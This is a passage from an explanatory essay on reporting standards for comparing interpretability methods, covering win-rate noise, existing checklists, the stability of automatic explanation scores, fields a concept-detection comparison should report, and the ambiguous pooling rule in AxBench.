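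Win rates are also noisy. If two methods are equally likely to win on each of 113 independent datasets, the win rate has a standard error of 4.7 percentage points, so anything from 41% to 59% is consistent with chance. The win rate also depends on how ties are counted, so a comparison needs a rule for them. Wu and colleagues counted each tie as half a win in their steering comparison, the same convention that AUROC uses for tied scores. Counting ties as losses would make a method look worse because it often matched the other method.

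## What a comparison should report

Readers can judge a lead of 0.02 AUROC only if the paper gives the details the lead depends on. Machine-learning conferences already require some of these details, but their reporting forms weren't designed for comparing interpretability methods.

### Existing standards

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist that covers data splits, hyperparameters and how they chose them, error bars and the variation behind them, computing resources, and access to code. REFORMS, a checklist that Sayash Kapoor and colleagues published in 2024, has 32 questions for scientists who use machine learning. It covers the choice of baselines and leakage, which happens when information from the test data influences training. The Association for Computational Linguistics publishes completed checklists alongside papers such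 as *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

These lists cover a paper as a whole, but a comparison needs the same details for every method. Authors could truthfully say they report their hyperparameters even if they tried 80 configurations of a new method and only one of the baseline. The general lists also have no questions about the layer and tokens, the pooling rule, the labels used to select a latent, or a text-only baseline.

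Interpretability researchers don't seem to have agreed on a standard of their own for AUROC comparisons. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that there is no shared protocol for comparing pooling rules, and that papers reporting gains from pooling often change the dataset, layer and method at once. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) describes weak consensus about which benchmarks to use for measuring SAE interpretability. Neither paper surveys AUROC comparisons in general, but it would be surprising if the field had a standard for those and none for pooling.

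### A checklist for automatic explanations

A more specialised checklist from July 2026 covers scores like SAEBench's autointerp, which measure how well one language model can predict a latent's activity from another model's description of that latent. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested how much these scores depend on the evaluation setup.

They studied four scores:

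| Score | Task for the scoring model | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the latent's value on each token | Correlation with the true values |
| Detection | Decide which texts activate the latent | AUROC |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether marked tokens fit the description | AUROC |
| Purity | Rate from 0 to 2 how well each text fits the description | Average precision when the latent ranks the texts |

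For the detection AUROC, the latent provides the labels and a language model provides the predictions, which reverses the roles in the comparisons above. The results still matter for concept detection because Wu and colleagues took AxBench's concepts from automatic descriptions of this kind.

The experiments used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with roughly 100 to 270 latents per condition. Van der Ben and colleagues varied the collection of texts, the random draw of examples from it, the model that wrote the description, and the wording of the description. They also compared three SAE designs while holding all of these fixed.

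On Pythia-160M, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, while the SAE design accounted for less than 7%. For purity, the draw accounted for 67% on Pythia-160M and 62% on Apertus-8B. The design's largest share was 11%, for detection scores on Apertus-8B, where the collection of texts accounted for 50%.

To measure whether individual latents keep their scores, they used the intraclass correlation:

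ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within a latent)

The variance within a latent comes from changing one part of the set-up. An ICC of 1 means the change has no effect, and an ICC near 0 means a latent's score under one condition gives almost no information about its score under another. Each cell lists Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
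|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Describing model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

A low ICC between collections can reflect real differences in the text, because a latent for programming terms should behave differently on code and on Wikipedia. But scores also changed a lot between the Pile and C4, which are both collections of general text. The choice of collection also affected which latents could be scored. On Pythia-160M, 258 of the sampled latents were active somewhere in the Pile texts and 215 in the Wikipedia texts.

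Two sets of ten latents picked at random from 250 would share 0.4 latents on average. When latents were ranked by simulation, detection or purity score, the top tens from different draws shared about that many or fewer. A researcher who selects individual latents, for example to steer with the ten best-scoring ones from a single draw, may therefore be using a nearly arbitrary set.

The problem is smaller for averages. If a new draw changes each latent's score independently, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 250 latents changes with a standard deviation of only about 0.013. Consistent with this, the average explanation score in Chanin's audit had a standard deviation of 0.004 between runs. But the choice of text collection can also change the average. Mean simulation scores on Pythia-160M ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across the four collections, while mean detection scores ranged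 from 0.655 to 0.688. A difference of 0.138 could easily reverse a comparison between papers that used different texts, although Van der Ben and colleagues call mean scores stable under most conditions.

The conclusion that researchers can't reliably attribute a difference between two designs to the designs themselves, if they used one collection of texts and one draw of latents, is too strong for designs tested side by side. On Pythia-160M, two designs differed by 0.44 standard deviations in simulation score, which is between three and five standard errors for 100 to 267 latents per design. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance in the draw, although it might not appear on other texts. The same two designs scored almost equally on fuzzing, so the gap doesn't establish that one is more interpretable in general. The evidence against comparing scores across papers is much stronger.

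Their minimum reporting checklist has five fields:

| Field | What authors should report |
|---|---|
| Texts | Name, size and subject area of the collection |
| Sampling | Number of activating examples and how the authors selected them |
| Draws | Number of independent draws, with a single draw acknowledged as a limitation |
| Describing model | Name and version |
| Stability | The ICC, the overlap between top-scoring latents, or both |

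They also propose a stability check, in which researchers repeat the evaluation with different draws and treat the scores with caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or the overlap is less than twice the chance level. In their experiments, all four scores fail the ICC criterion on both models.

The checklist omits the scoring model and the layer. Papers should report these too, because Van der Ben and colleagues kept both fixed and acknowledge that either could affect the scores. The variance shares are approximate because of how the experiments were designed.

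### Fields for a detection comparison

A checklist for concept detection needs different fields, and authors should complete the first four separately for each method.

| Field | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Label budget, including labels for tuning and for selecting latents | A method with more labels may win for that reason alone. |
| Number of configurations tried, and the range of each setting | A wider search raises a method's expected score. |
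| Data used for each choice | Choosing on the test set inflates the result. |
| Layer, tokens and pooling rule | Any of these can change which method wins. |
| Class balance and the source of the negatives | Precision depends on the balance, and easy negatives can make a detector look more specific than it is. |
| Test texts per concept, and any that the authors excluded | The number limits how small a difference the test can detect, and exclusions may remove the hard cases. |
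| Recall at a low false-positive rate | AUROC can hide poor performance at the thresholds a monitor would use. |
| Uncertainty and the sources of variation it covers | A lead may hold for new test texts but not for new training texts or concepts. |
| Text-only baseline | Wording alone may explain a high score. |
| Results for each concept | An average can hide failures and depend on a few unusual concepts. |
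| Code | Readers can check whether the description matches what the authors ran. |

*PoolBench* shows that some of these fields can be reported briefly. It varies the pooling rule and keeps the texts, the layer and the method for constructing concept directions fixed. It gives the passage length as 300 to 500 tokens, which matters because a maximum tends to rise with the number of tokens, even in texts without the concept. It also gives a 95% interval of ±0.0276 AUROC for one fold and ±0.0097 for the average over concepts, and sets 0.05 as the smallest difference the test should detect. Readers can therefore tell that a lead of 0.02 in a single fold is too small to rely on.

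If authors published every method's score for every test text, readers could calculate AUROC for each concept, find recall at any false-positive rate, and run a paired test between any two methods. For a benchmark the size of AxBench, with 12 methods, 500 concepts, 72 test texts per concept and four combinations of model and layer, that is about 1.7 million numbers, which fit in an ordinary data file. Authors would still have to report separately how many labels and configurations each method used.

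### Five published comparisons

Published comparisons usually report many of these fields, but leaving out just one can change how readers should interpret the result. The table gives examples from five comparisons but doesn't fully audit any of them.

| Comparison | Stated | Partly stated or absent |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Labels per concept, layers, class balance, text-only baselines, code | Pooling rule: partly stated, because two descriptions conflict |
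| Kantamneni and colleagues | Training sizes, configurations per classifier, selection data, main layer | Number of datasets in the whole-text test: partly stated, because the sample size of 60 doesn't fit the win rates |
| Tillman and Mossing | Datasets, trained methods, scoring of the prompt | Label budget: partly stated, because the learning curves omit labels used to choose settings |
| Wiryadi | Selection procedure, number of test pairs, significance tests | Text-only baseline: partly stated, because the prompts had no training on the probe's labelled pairs |
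| Goodfire | Classifiers tried, source of the training and test messages, recall and F1 | Logistic regression on raw activations of real messages: absent |

The uncounted tuning labels and Goodfire's missing score are more important gaps than the uncertain sample size, because they could change which method a practitioner should choose. That uncertainty affects only the precision of the win rates in one test.

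### The pooling rule in AxBench

AxBench is an example of a paper that reports a field unclearly. In the March 2025 copy, Wu and colleagues give the pooling rule as the maximum in the method and as the mean in the results.

The two rules can favour different methods. Suppose a sparse latent and a dense direction each score one positive and one negative text, all 100 tokens long. These scores are invented:

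| Detector | Text | Token scores | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse latent | Positive | 8 on two tokens, 0 on the rest | 8 | 0.16 |
| Sparse latent | Negative | 1 on 30 tokens, 0 on the rest | 1 | 0.30 |
| Dense direction | Positive | 1 on every token | 1 | 1.00 |
| Dense direction | Negative | 5 on one token, 0 on the rest | 5 | 0.05 |

The latent ranks its two texts correctly only with the maximum, and the dense direction does so only with the mean. Real detectors won't differ this neatly, but a reader who doesn't know which rule was used can't tell whether it helped one of the methods.

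The ambiguity particularly affects the SAE latents chosen with labels, because Wu and colleagues chose them by maximum activation. If they also used the maximum to score the test texts, the selection rule matched the scoring rule. If they used the mean, the two rules differed, which could account for some of the remaining 0.025 gap between these latents and difference-in-means.

The abstract of the published conference paper and the instructions for the public code don't resolve the conflict, because neither names a pooling rule. Wu and colleagues do provide commands for training, detection and evaluation, a separate command for the test with 100 negatives per positive, and a file listing the configurations they used. They also provide the notebook that they say produced all the results in the paper. Tracing the scoring code that supplies that notebook would settle the question. Anyone who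 cites the AxBench detection scores without doing so should not attribute them to either rule.

### Objections to checklists

Reporting takes effort that researchers could spend on better experiments, but the amount varies greatly by item. Researchers already know the layer, the pooling rule and the number of labels, so reporting them takes a few lines, and a script can record every configuration it tries. Repeating the training to measure uncertainty is also manageable for linear probes. Activation oracles need much more compute, and five training runs of the 70-billion-parameter version would take about 450 GPU-hours.

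A reasonable checklist would therefore require authors to disclose what they did, but not to run every useful experiment. Van der Ben and colleagues, for example, allow authors to use a single random draw if they acknowledge the limitation. They also recommend varying the draws first because this form of repetition takes the fewest resources, while varying several parts of the set-up at once quickly takes many more.

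Authors can also fill in a checklist without much care. AxBench would satisfy a form that only had a box for "pooling rule stated", because it describes a rule in two places. Requiring the value itself would work better, with one row per method and separate entries for fitting, selecting and scoring. An author who has to write "maximum" or "mean" in each entry is more likely to notice a conflict, and a reviewer can see if one method had 80 configurations and another had one. The entries can still be wrong, so they don't replace code.

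The objection that a standard could freeze methods too early is stronger. SAEBench included the TPP and SCR tests in 2025, and a year later Chanin recommended that researchers stop using both. A standard that required those tests would have encouraged researchers to design SAEs that score well on unreliable measures. Similarly, requiring every comparison to use the last token would disadvantage methods that work better with the whole text.

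Requiring disclosure avoids most of this danger, because authors can still choose any layer, pooling rule or measure as long as they report it. But disclosure alone doesn't make results comparable. If ten papers report ten different pooling rules, readers still can't tell how the methods would rank under the same one. Researchers can address this by testing each method in a common configuration as well as in its best one. A benchmark is a better place than a checklist to define the common configuration, because its maintainers can release a new version when a better test becomes available.

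Even a carefully completed form can omit a mistake its authors don't know about. Johny and Sankoorikal found the random starting weights in the seizure-detection study by running the published code.
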